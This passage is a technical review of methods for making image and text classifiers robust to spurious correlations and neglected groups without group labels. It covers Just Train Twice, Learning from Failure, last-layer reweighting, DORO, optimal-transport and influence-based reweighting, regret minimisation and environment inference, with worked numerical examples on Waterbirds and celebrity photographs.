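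### Just Train Twice

The simplest method comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It has three steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for T epochs (passes through the training data), then stop.
2. Collect the error set E, the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, counting each example in E λ times and every other example once.

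The second model therefore minimizes

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

With λ = 1 this is ERM again.

T has to be chosen carefully, because a model trained too briefly gets examples of every kind wrong, and one trained too long fits all its training data and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used 60 epochs, with a very low learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters to slow the fitting down. On the celebrity photographs, a much larger dataset, they stopped after one epoch. When they varied T on Waterbirds between 20 and 100 epochs, the final model did well for values from 40 to 60 and worse towards either end of the range.

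Liu and colleagues report how common each Waterbirds group is in the error set, which is enough to reconstruct approximate counts. The table shows how the groups' shares of the total weight change at λ = 100, the value they used.

| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share of weight under ERM | Share of weight at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
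| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |

The 49 waterbirds on land in the error set have a weight of 100 each and the other 7 have a weight of 1, for a total of 4,907. The weight of all the images is 257 × 100 + 4,538 = 30,238, so the group's share is 16.2%, about 14 times what it was. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of the weight right under ERM but only 61% after reweighting, less than the 64% it would get by always answering "waterbird".

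A larger λ would change little, because as λ grows, each group's share of the weight approaches its share of the error set. Waterbirds on land make up 19% of the error set, so no value of λ can give them more than 19% of the weight.

Nearly half the weight goes to waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images end up in the error set because waterbirds are the rarer class. The extra weight on them seems to help, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the division of weight among the groups mattered far more than the particular images.

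Keeping the error set fixed was also important. Liu and colleagues tried updating it during the second round of training, which makes the method more like CVaR DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10. They also tracked CVaR DRO's highest-loss examples, which included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land at some points in training, while the fixed error set held nearly 90%. They leave open why a fixed set works better and when the method as a whole can be expected to work.

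### Learning from Failure

The method of Nam and colleagues, which is a year older, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Let p be the probability that it gives to the correct label. Ordinary training would use the cross-entropy loss, −log p. The biased network instead minimizes the generalized cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q) / q,

with q = 0.7. Its gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the network, is p^q times the gradient of the ordinary loss. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on examples it already handles well and becomes more and more committed to whatever it learned first.

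The main network uses the ordinary loss, but with a weight on each example x:

W(x) = CE_B(x) / (CE_B(x) + CE_M(x)),

where CE_B and CE_M are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the main network. Suppose the main network is still undecided and gives every correct label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the biased network gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30 and the weight is 2.30/2.99 = 0.77. If it gives a waterbird on water 0.99, its loss is 0.01 and the weight is 0.014. The first image counts about 54 times as much as the second. Both networks update on every batch, so the weights keep changing, and Nam and colleagues smooth the losses over time to keep training stable.

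The method depends on the unusual loss. On the colored digits, the full method reached 74.0% accuracy, but when the first network used ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% of plain training. A network trained to the end with ordinary cross-entropy also learns something about the digits' shapes, so its losses no longer distinguish the exceptions. Just Train Twice deals with the same problem by stopping the first network's training early.

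Nam and colleagues acknowledge two assumptions: the misleading feature is easier to learn than the right one, and the training data contain some exceptions. They argue that this asks little of an overseer, who only has to say whether the data fit that pattern. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, reply that the first model is not guaranteed to rely heavily on the misleading feature. In their version of the colored digits, the label matched the shape 75% of the time and the color 85%. When they reversed the link with color for the test, Learning from Failure scored 21%, compared with 72% for a network trained on shape alone. A quarter of the labels in that dataset contradict the shape, so the main network would have high losses on those examples even if it learned the right feature.

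### Keeping the features and retraining the last layer

Both of these methods train a whole new network, which may be unnecessary. Most of a classifier's layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. A network that fails on waterbirds over land might lack the features that describe the bird, or it might have them but give too much weight to the background.

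*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether networks that do poorly on rare groups have still learned the features they need. An ERM network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. With the backgrounds replaced by plain gray, it reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on backgrounds unrelated to the birds. Even a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had therefore already learned features for recognizing birds.

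These networks had previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so some of the features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy handwritten digit in the top half, which served as the misleading clue, and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When it matched in every image, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves didn't match. A new last layer still worked well in that case if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

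Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, therefore trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from every group. In this set the background carries no information about the bird, so relying on it would not improve the new layer's predictions. Building the set requires group labels, so the method is not group-agnostic.

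Automatic Feature Reweighting removes that requirement. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it fits them almost perfectly. They then run it on the other 20%. Unlike the first model in Just Train Twice, this one needs no early stopping, because a network that has memorized its own training examples still fails on new ones from the neglected groups. Each held-out example i gets a weight

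μᵢ ∝ exp(−γ pᵢ) / n(yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, n(yᵢ) is the number of held-out examples in the same class, and γ sets how much more the poorly predicted examples count. The last layer then trains on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from its original values.

At γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 weighs about 63 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.99. On Waterbirds, the four groups' shares of the weight were 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, which is close to an even split. But a random fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and they receive at least 15% of the weight. The penalty is there partly to keep the new layer from overfitting to so few images. Some of the improvement comes from balancing the two classes, which is all the weighting does at γ = 0. Qiu and colleagues saw a significant gain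 over ERM even then, since the smallest group belongs to the rarer class.

The weights worked less well on the celebrity photographs. The second-worst group there is 14 times as large as the worst group, blond men, and receives most of the extra weight. To see whether a better formula would help, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find weights that balance the groups as evenly as possible, using only the first model's predictions and the class label. The network could not balance them either, because those inputs do not contain enough information. Just Train Twice has the same limitation.

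Retraining the last layer can help only if the needed features reach that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) write in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy.

### MARLA

Gourabathina and colleagues restrict the last-layer change further. Their method, Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation (MARLA), uses the same 80/20 split. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γu), where u = 1 − p is the total probability that the ERM model assigns to wrong labels. This is the Automatic Feature Reweighting formula without the adjustment for class size.

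The next step is new. Let zᵢ be the list of features for example i, and z̄ the weighted average of these lists. MARLA computes the weighted covariance matrix,

Σ_w = Σᵢ μᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

which describes how the features vary among the examples that the model handles badly. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which those examples vary most. MARLA keeps the first k of them as the columns of a matrix V and adds a correction to the logits f(x):

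f(x) + Aᵀ Vᵀ z(x).

Training adjusts only A to lower the weighted loss. A starts at zero, so the model begins as a copy of the ERM model. With 2,048 features, two classes and k = 5, A has 10 entries, compared with 4,096 weights in a full last layer.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features and that, among the heavily weighted examples, the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The leading direction is the first feature, which accounts for 90% of the variance. With k = 1, MARLA can change how the first feature affects the logits but not how the second does. This keeps the model from fitting random patterns in the second feature. It is a handicap if the second feature identifies the bird, because a direction with large variance is not necessarily useful for telling the classes apart.

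Gourabathina and colleagues offer some evidence that the directions are useful. They designed synthetic data to suit the method, with K neglected groups that each needed a separate direction. The correction restored worst-group accuracy once it used K directions, whereas directions from the unweighted covariance gave no improvement, however many were used. On all five real datasets they compared, the restricted correction had higher worst-group accuracy than retraining the whole last layer.

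They also argue that because u lies between 0 and 1, a few examples with extremely low confidence cannot dominate, but whether this holds depends on γ. In one of their synthetic experiments γ was 100, so an example with p = 0 would outweigh one with p = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000.

The paper reports other limits of MARLA. The weights depend on the ERM model's probabilities, so wrong labels, poisoned data or badly calibrated confidence can direct the correction to the wrong examples. Making the model uniformly more or less confident did little harm in tests, but the paper does not claim robustness to less regular errors. MARLA also can't recover features that the network encoded poorly or never learned.

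### The case for the family, and where group labels return

The best argument for these methods is that they replace the list with a single assumption, that the network learns shortcuts early. Group DRO requires someone to name the background in one dataset and gender in another. Just Train Twice uses the same procedure on bird photographs and online comments, and it can detect a shortcut nobody has thought of if the assumption holds. Experiments also support the assumption.

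These methods also take little compute, especially the last-layer methods. Qiu and colleagues found that Automatic Feature Reweighting took on average 6% longer than ERM. Just Train Twice took about three times as long as ERM, partly because repeating the error set enlarges the second dataset (from 4,795 entries to 30,238 in the Waterbirds example).

However, every method has settings, and researchers have mostly chosen them with the help of group labels.

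| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | None | T, λ, learning rate and penalty, by worst-group accuracy on validation data |
| Learning from Failure | None | q, in later comparisons; originally fixed at 0.7 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | For the balanced set that trains the last layer | Strength of one penalty |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | None | γ, penalty and stopping time |
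| MARLA | None | k and γ if labels exist; otherwise accuracy on the worst class |

Kirichenko and colleagues object that anyone who has group labels should train on them, not just use them for tuning. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the number of labels. With only five labeled validation images from Waterbirds, Automatic Feature Reweighting got nearly its full improvement, while Deep Feature Reweighting overfitted and did worse than ERM. With plenty of labels, Deep Feature Reweighting was better on the celebrity photographs.

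Liu and colleagues also cut the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images without losing accuracy. These figures look better than they otherwise would because the validation set was deliberately balanced, so 119 of its images include about 13 waterbirds on land. A sample of that size with the training set's proportions would include only one or two, too few to measure accuracy on that group.

An overseer who has not recognized a group cannot tune on its accuracy and has to use another measure, such as average accuracy or accuracy on the worst class. When Liu and colleagues tuned CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice on average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell sharply for all three.

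## Is high loss a reliable sign of an overlooked group?

CVaR DRO, Just Train Twice and similar methods give extra weight to examples with high loss, assuming that many of them come from overlooked groups. This assumption is reasonable when those groups are not too rare and nearly all the labels are right. Otherwise, most of the extra weight can go to other examples. An overlooked group can also have low loss if the network has memorized the group's training examples or if the group's labels contain the same mistake that the model makes.

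### How many of the mistakes come from exceptions

Garg and colleagues derive a formula for the favorable case. Let ρ be the share of examples in which a misleading attribute matches the label, such as birds over their usual background. The remaining share, 1 − ρ, are the exceptions. With probability 1 − ε, the first model predicts the label that goes with the attribute, so with two classes its error rate is ε on examples that fit the correlation and 1 − ε on exceptions. Mistakes on exceptions make up (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of all the data and other mistakes make up ερ, so

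share of exceptions in the error set = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues use ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02. Out of 10,000 examples, 500 would be exceptions, and the model would get 490 of them wrong, along with 190 of the other 9,500. Exceptions would therefore make up 72% of its errors (490/680), compared with 5% of the data.

The same formula gives a much lower share for a rarer group. If exceptions are 0.1% of the data, 10,000 examples contain 10 of them. The model gets 9.8 of these wrong on average, along with 199.8 of the other 9,990, so exceptions make up 9.8/209.6, or about 5%, of its mistakes. That is still 47 times their share of the data. Exceptions make up more than half of the error set only if 1 − ρ is greater than ε. When exceptions are one in a thousand, the first model would therefore have to depart from the shortcut in fewer than one in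 a thousand cases.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Suppose 10% of the labels in the first example are flipped at random and the model's predictions stay the same.

| Kind of example | Number | Number in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Exception, right label | 450 | 441 |
| Exception, wrong label | 50 | 1 |
| Fits the correlation, right label | 8,550 | 171 |
| Fits the correlation, wrong label | 950 | 931 |

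The error set now has 1,544 members, of which 442 (29%) are exceptions and about 60% are mislabeled. Another 49 exceptions are missing from the error set because their wrong label happens to match the background, as when someone labels a waterbird on land as a landbird. If exceptions were 0.1% of the data and 10% of the labels were wrong, exceptions would be less than 1% of the error set.

Real error sets can be less favorable than the formula predicts, even without added noise. In the Waterbirds error set that Liu and colleagues used for Just Train Twice, about 117 of the 257 images (46%) were exceptions. The set included only about half of the exceptions in the training data. The formula assumes that the model follows the background equally often in every group, but this model did not.

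Garg and colleagues also tested how well a model's mistakes identify groups. Their method splits each class into an easy branch, for examples the first model got right, and a hard branch for the rest. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. On skin images, where many benign lesions have a colored patch next to them, the hard branch captured only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch.

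They acknowledge that the signal fails if the exceptions are easy to learn. This is often harmless, since a group that is easy to learn may not need help. In one of their tests, with a rare handwritten digit, ordinary training already reached 93.9% on the worst group.

### What extra weight does to wrong labels

A method can still work when exceptions make up a small share of the error set. If Just Train Twice used λ = 100 in the example with a group of 0.1%, the group's share of the total weight would rise to 3.2%. The other examples in the error set would also gain weight, but their labels are correct, so they would not teach the second model anything false.

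Wrong labels do more damage. In the example with 10% of labels flipped, λ = 100 would raise wrong labels' share of the weight from 10% to 57%. Among the examples that fit the correlation, wrong labels would outweigh right ones by more than three to one, so the second model could lower its weighted loss by getting typical cases wrong. Right labels would outweigh wrong ones there only with λ below 11, which would also help the exceptions less.

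In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped training labels in the Waterbirds dataset. With 10% flipped, the worst-group accuracy of Automatic Feature Reweighting fell from 88.3% to 58.7%. With 30% flipped, it was 52.9%. Group DRO, which also shifts weight according to loss, fell from 90.6% to 52.2% with 30% flipped.

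### Discarding the most extreme losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*DORO*, 2021) found that DRO can train poorly even without artificial noise. They trained a small network on 5,049 records to predict whether a person would commit another crime. Under both CVaR and chi-square DRO, accuracy fluctuated during training and stayed below that of ERM. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

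This shows that the high-loss examples caused DRO's trouble, but not what those examples were. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss could also remove most of a neglected group. The test measured accuracy only for white people, non-white people, men and women, so harm to a smaller group might not have shown up.

Their method, Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization (DORO), does the cleaning during training. In each batch, it ignores the share s of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 1,000, s = 1% and α = 10%, CVaR-DORO drops the 10 examples with the highest losses and trains on the 99 with the next highest. The table gives its worst-group accuracy on the crime records and on two larger datasets.

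| Training method | Crime records | Celebrity photographs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO did better than the matching version of DRO in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings and the stopping time, because they found no satisfactory way to choose them without labels.

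They also prove a bound for data in which up to a share s comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. For every group that makes up at least α of the clean data,

L_g ≤ max{ 3 · CVaR_{α,s} , (3σ/α) · √(s/(1 − s)) },

where CVaR_{α,s} is the CVaR after discarding, and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss of any model under consideration. The second term does not depend on how well training goes. With α = 10% and s = 1%, it is 3.0σ. For the zero-one loss, σ can be as high as 1, and a bound of 3.0 on an error rate is useless.

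The larger difficulty is that the outlier distribution can be arbitrary, so it could be a neglected group. A hundred images with high loss might be mislabeled, or they might be correctly labeled examples of something rare, and a rule based only on losses treats both cases the same way. If s is at least as large as the group's prevalence, DORO can ignore every member of the group.

The celebrity photographs come close to this situation. The smallest group made up 0.8% of the training images. In a test with α = 20%, worst-group accuracy was highest at s = 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues suspect is about the dataset's true noise rate. Worst-group accuracy fell when s was too large, possibly because the method had started to discard the group it should protect, but the paper doesn't report which images DORO discarded.

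A person could review the high-loss examples by hand. In a dataset of 162,770 photographs, 0.5% is only 814 images, and a reviewer can often tell a wrong label from an unusual case. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains was looking through a network's mistakes. High loss may therefore be more useful for choosing what to review than for setting weights automatically. The workload depends on what share of the mistakes are exceptions, though. In the example with a group of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to check about 210 mistakes to find ten exceptions.

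### Do wrong labels have a different pattern of loss?

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest that loss varies erratically over time on mislabeled examples but stays high on examples from neglected groups. If so, training on the examples with the highest loss would select neglected groups more steadily than mislabeled ones. An overseer could then record how often each example is among those with the highest loss, which would be more informative than its loss at any one time.

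Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% or 20% of the training labels flipped. They trained five networks, each on a different share of every batch, ranging from the half with the highest losses to the whole batch. They then tested how well disagreement among the networks distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those of other datasets. With 20% of labels flipped and photographs of house numbers as the other dataset, the AUC was 0.889, compared with 0.838 for a version that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples.

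So selecting by loss still helped on this task when a fifth of the labels were wrong. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the test had no neglected groups and the paper does not report which examples the networks selected. The selection was also mild, since the top half of a batch has room for all the mislabeled examples and many others. With CVaR at α = 1%, there would be twenty times as many mislabeled examples as places in the selection.

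There is also reason to expect the opposite pattern. Once a network has learned to recognize the birds themselves, its loss on correctly labeled exceptions falls, but its loss on wrong labels stays high until it memorizes them. The poor results of Automatic Feature Reweighting and DRO on noisy data also suggest that an overseer shouldn't expect the noise problem to resolve without intervention.

### Comparing examples with a trusted set

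Jo and colleagues use optimal transport instead of loss as a signal. Optimal transport measures the difference between two sets of examples by finding the way to move one onto the other that minimizes the total squared distance between their features. An already trained network computes these features. The method moves the training data onto a reference set of validation examples with correct labels and group labels, mostly or entirely from the neglected groups. It compares examples only within the same recorded class.

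The calculation gives each training example i a value fᵢ, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. A low value means that the example resembles the reference set. Training then uses the weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 6.3 for landbirds on water, compared with 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. If someone has recorded a landbird on land as a waterbird, the method compares it with real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets little weight even though its loss may be high.

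Jo and colleagues compared this with KNN-RAD, a method that corrects labels to agree with those of similar examples and then retrains the last layer. They ran one test with labels flipped throughout the training data and another with labels flipped only in the neglected groups, which were birds on mismatched backgrounds and blond men.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 30% of all labels flipped | 60% flipped in neglected groups only |
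|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds, optimal transport | 90.9% | 85.3% | 78.3% |
| Celebrity photographs, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 70.2% | 63.7% |
| Celebrity photographs, optimal transport | 90.4% | 78.2% | 84.8% |

Label errors concentrated in neglected groups are easy to overlook. Mislabeling 60% of the two neglected groups in Waterbirds would affect about 144 labels, or 3% of the training set. In the celebrity photographs, the same proportion would be about 830 labels, or 0.5%. An audit of randomly chosen labels would find a low error rate in both cases. But most waterbirds on land would be labeled "landbird", so correcting labels to match similar examples would tend to replace right labels with wrong ones.

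Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a trusted set differently. They train a network on 90% of the training data, then retrain its last layer on the remaining 10%. For each example in that 10%, they estimate how slightly more weight would change the retrained model's loss on a trusted set with group labels. They increase the weight of examples that would lower the loss on the worst-performing groups and reduce the weight of those that would raise it. Giving more weight to a wrongly labelled example usually raises the loss on the trusted set, however high the example's own loss is.

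Flipping up to 40% of the labels in the 10% portion lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only slightly, and nearly all the mislabeled exceptions ended up with weights close to zero. The flips did not affect the data that trained the rest of the network, so this was an easier test than Jo and colleagues'.

Both methods tolerate a lot of label noise because the trusted set supplies information that the noisy labels lack. That set has to include correctly labeled examples from the neglected groups. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from it. These methods therefore suit an overseer who has already recognized a group and can label a small sample of it.

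### Neglected groups with low loss

Once a network has memorized its training data, its training loss is close to zero even for groups it will fail on in deployment. This is why Just Train Twice stops training the first model early and Automatic Feature Reweighting uses held-out examples.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a signal that works after the network has memorized its training data. The idea is that the network classifies examples that follow the correlation by a shared rule but learns each exception individually, so its predictions on the exceptions change more easily. Kumar blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. This requires two predictions per image and no group labels.

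On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Its recall, the share of exceptions that it flagged, was 70.4%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were exceptions, was 36.6% (169 of 462). Liu and colleagues' error set had lower recall (about 49%) and higher precision (about 46%), though they used a different network.

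Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new model that sampled equally from the four resulting sets. This raised waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training images to about 13%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for a model balanced with the true group labels. The low precision did little harm, presumably because most of the wrongly flagged images were ordinary and correctly labeled.

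These results come from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. The choice of blur may also matter more than the explanation suggests. Blurring removes fine detail, such as the shape of a beak, and keeps broad areas of color, such as the sea. A network that can no longer recognize the bird may rely on the background instead, which gives the wrong answer for the exceptions. If the shortcut were a fine detail, like the thin tube of a chest drain, blurring could erase it and flag the wrong images.

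The test probably does not solve the problem of wrong labels either. If a network has memorized the wrong label "waterbird" for one image of a landbird on land, blurring that image may well change the network's answer to "landbird", and the test would then flag the image.

### When the labels contain the overseer's own error

Random labeling mistakes tend to produce high loss, but if whoever labels the data makes the same mistake throughout a group, a model that learns the mistake has a low loss on that group. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found 40% of degenerative joint cases labeled as normal. A model that also called those cases normal would agree with the labels, so its loss on them would be low.

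Held-out data would not help, because their labels would contain the same mistake. If the mistake is common enough, the few correctly labeled cases are the ones with high loss. DORO might then discard them as outliers, and KNN-RAD might change their labels to the wrong ones. The only remedy is better information from outside the data, such as a second opinion from a specialist, a biopsy, or a record of what later happened to the patient. The same problem can occur when people rate a language model's answers.

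### Noise that no model can remove

A label can be correct and still unpredictable. Two people with identical records may differ in whether they commit another crime, so even the best model will have a high loss on some cases. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, show how this misleads DRO when the loss is the squared error. Let Y be the outcome, h(X) the model's prediction from the input X, and h₀(X) the average outcome among cases with that input. For a group g,

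E_g[(h(X) − Y)²] = E_g[(h(X) − h₀(X))²] + E_g[Var(Y | X)].

The leftmost term is the loss. The middle term measures how far the model is from the best possible prediction, and the last is noise that no model with these inputs can remove. When a model trains on a single distribution, the noise is constant and doesn't affect which model is best. But the noise can differ between groups, so the group with the highest loss may be the noisiest one, even if the model predicts that group as well as possible.

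Suppose outcomes are 0 or 1, and are fair coin flips in group A but fully predictable in group B. The lowest possible squared loss is 0.25 on A and 0 on B. Regret is a model's loss on a group minus the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach there.

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Regret on A | Regret on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Model 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

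Group DRO selects Model 1 because its worst group loss is 0.25, compared with 0.26 for Model 2. But Model 1 neglects group B, while Model 2 is nearly optimal on both groups. Minimizing the worst regret, which Agarwal and Zhang proposed in 2022, selects Model 2.

That approach requires a separate model for each group to find the lowest possible loss. Hastings and colleagues replace these models with an adversary, a function f(X) that tries to predict the model's errors. For each group, it maximizes

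E_g[2(Y − h(X)) f(X) − f(X)²].

If f is flexible enough, the best choice is h₀(X) − h(X), and the maximum equals the middle term of the decomposition above. On group A, Model 1 predicts 0.5 and is off by +0.5 or −0.5 equally often, whatever the input. No function of the input can predict the sign, so the maximum is 0. If Model 1 is always 0.4 too low on group B, f = 0.4 gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.16. The adversary thus separates neglect from noise by checking whether the errors follow a pattern. In experiments on synthetic data and the celebrity photographs, this method performed about as well as minimizing regret and took less time.

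Both methods need a list of groups, and even for a listed group, the best achievable loss can be hard to know. A model trained on the 56 waterbirds on land could memorize them and reach zero training loss, which would be a poor estimate of the loss achievable on new images. Waterbirds also gives every member of a group the same label. A model that always answers "waterbird" is perfect on waterbirds on land, so the lowest possible loss is zero and regret is the same as loss. Comparing a model's loss with the best achievable loss is more informative for groups that contain both labels, such as the patients of one hospital.

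The benchmark also depends on the model's inputs. A collapsed lung that is invisible on one X-ray may be obvious on another taken from a different angle, so better inputs may reduce what looks like irreducible noise. Because h₀ is an average of recorded outcomes, it also includes any mistakes that people consistently make when recording them. To find a group that nobody has recognized, an overseer can only look for patterns in the model's errors across the whole dataset. With limited data, a flexible enough search will also find patterns in pure noise.

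### Loss and the cost of a mistake

Even when loss is measured accurately, an overseer cannot judge from it how much a mistake matters. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. If a network assigns a collapsed lung a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 whether or not the patient has a chest drain, although missing the collapse is far more dangerous without one.

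Cross-entropy depends on the probability a model gives the correct label, so it isn't a count of mistakes either. In a task with two classes, a probability of 0.49 is a mistake with a loss of 0.71, while 0.51 is a right answer with a loss of 0.67. A probability of 0.01 is also a mistake, but its loss is 4.61. A method that weights examples in proportion to their loss would give the second mistake over six times the weight of the first, even if both had the same consequences for the patient.

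An overseer can correct for this by weighting the loss on each example by the harm a mistake would cause. If a mistake causes 1 unit of harm in group A and 100 in group B, an error rate of 30% on A causes an expected harm of 0.3 per case, and an error rate of 1% on B causes an expected harm of 1. Group B then deserves more attention, though its error rate is thirty times lower. But somebody has to know which cases belong to B before they can give them a higher weight, so a dangerous group that nobody has recognized gets the same weight as the cases around it.

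## Can hidden groups be inferred from the data alone?

If overseers knew which cases belonged to a neglected group, they could inspect those cases, weight them by the harm a mistake would cause, or train with Group DRO. Some methods therefore try to infer the groups from the training data and then train as if the groups were known. This often works on benchmarks, but no method can infer the right groups for every dataset, because two situations that call for different groups can produce exactly the same data. So each method depends on an assumption about the groups or on information beyond the inputs and labels.

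### Features with a stable relation to the label

Many of these methods come from invariant learning, which assumes that the data come from several environments. An environment is a part of the data in which spurious correlations have a particular strength, such as the X-rays from one hospital. Invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write this requirement as

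E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂],

where Φ(x) stands for the features that the model extracts from input x. For every value h of those features, the average label has to be the same in any two environments e₁ and e₂.

The standard test is the version of the colored digits on which Learning from Failure did badly. It has two classes, and the designers flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training environments. Color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%. ERM relies on color, which matches the label only 10% of the time in the test environment.

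Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns the requirement into a training objective. In its practical form, it minimizes

Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖ ), with w = 1,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e and w is a number that multiplies the model's logits. If the gradient is not zero, the model could lower its loss in that environment just by becoming more or less confident. Take a model that gives a probability of 0.85 to the label that goes with the color. It is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, and the gradients are +0.087 and −0.087. A model that gives 0.75 to the label that goes with the shape has a gradient of zero in both, so it pays no penalty.

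Group DRO over the same two environments would instead select the color model, because its worst error is 20% and the shape model's is 25%. Group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the two environments, and color is the better predictor in all of them. IRM is designed for environments outside that set.

IRM has weaknesses even when someone supplies the environments. Creager and colleagues note that its guarantee holds only under restrictive assumptions, such as having many environments and a linear process that generates the data. They also cite a careful comparison in which neither IRM nor other invariant methods consistently beat ERM on new environments.

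### Splitting the data to expose a model's bias

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, constructs environments when nobody has recorded any:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible.
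3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or Group DRO.

The second step maximizes IRM's penalty with the model held fixed:

‖∇_w (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)‖

Suppose the reference model uses only color. Images whose color matches the label push w up and the others push it down, and the two effects cancel over the pooled data. The gradient is therefore largest, at about 0.22, when the split completely separates matches from mismatches. On the same scale, it is 0.04 for the designers' own environments. Color always predicts the label correctly in one inferred environment and never in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. An invariant learner trained on this split is penalized heavily for using color but not for using shape.

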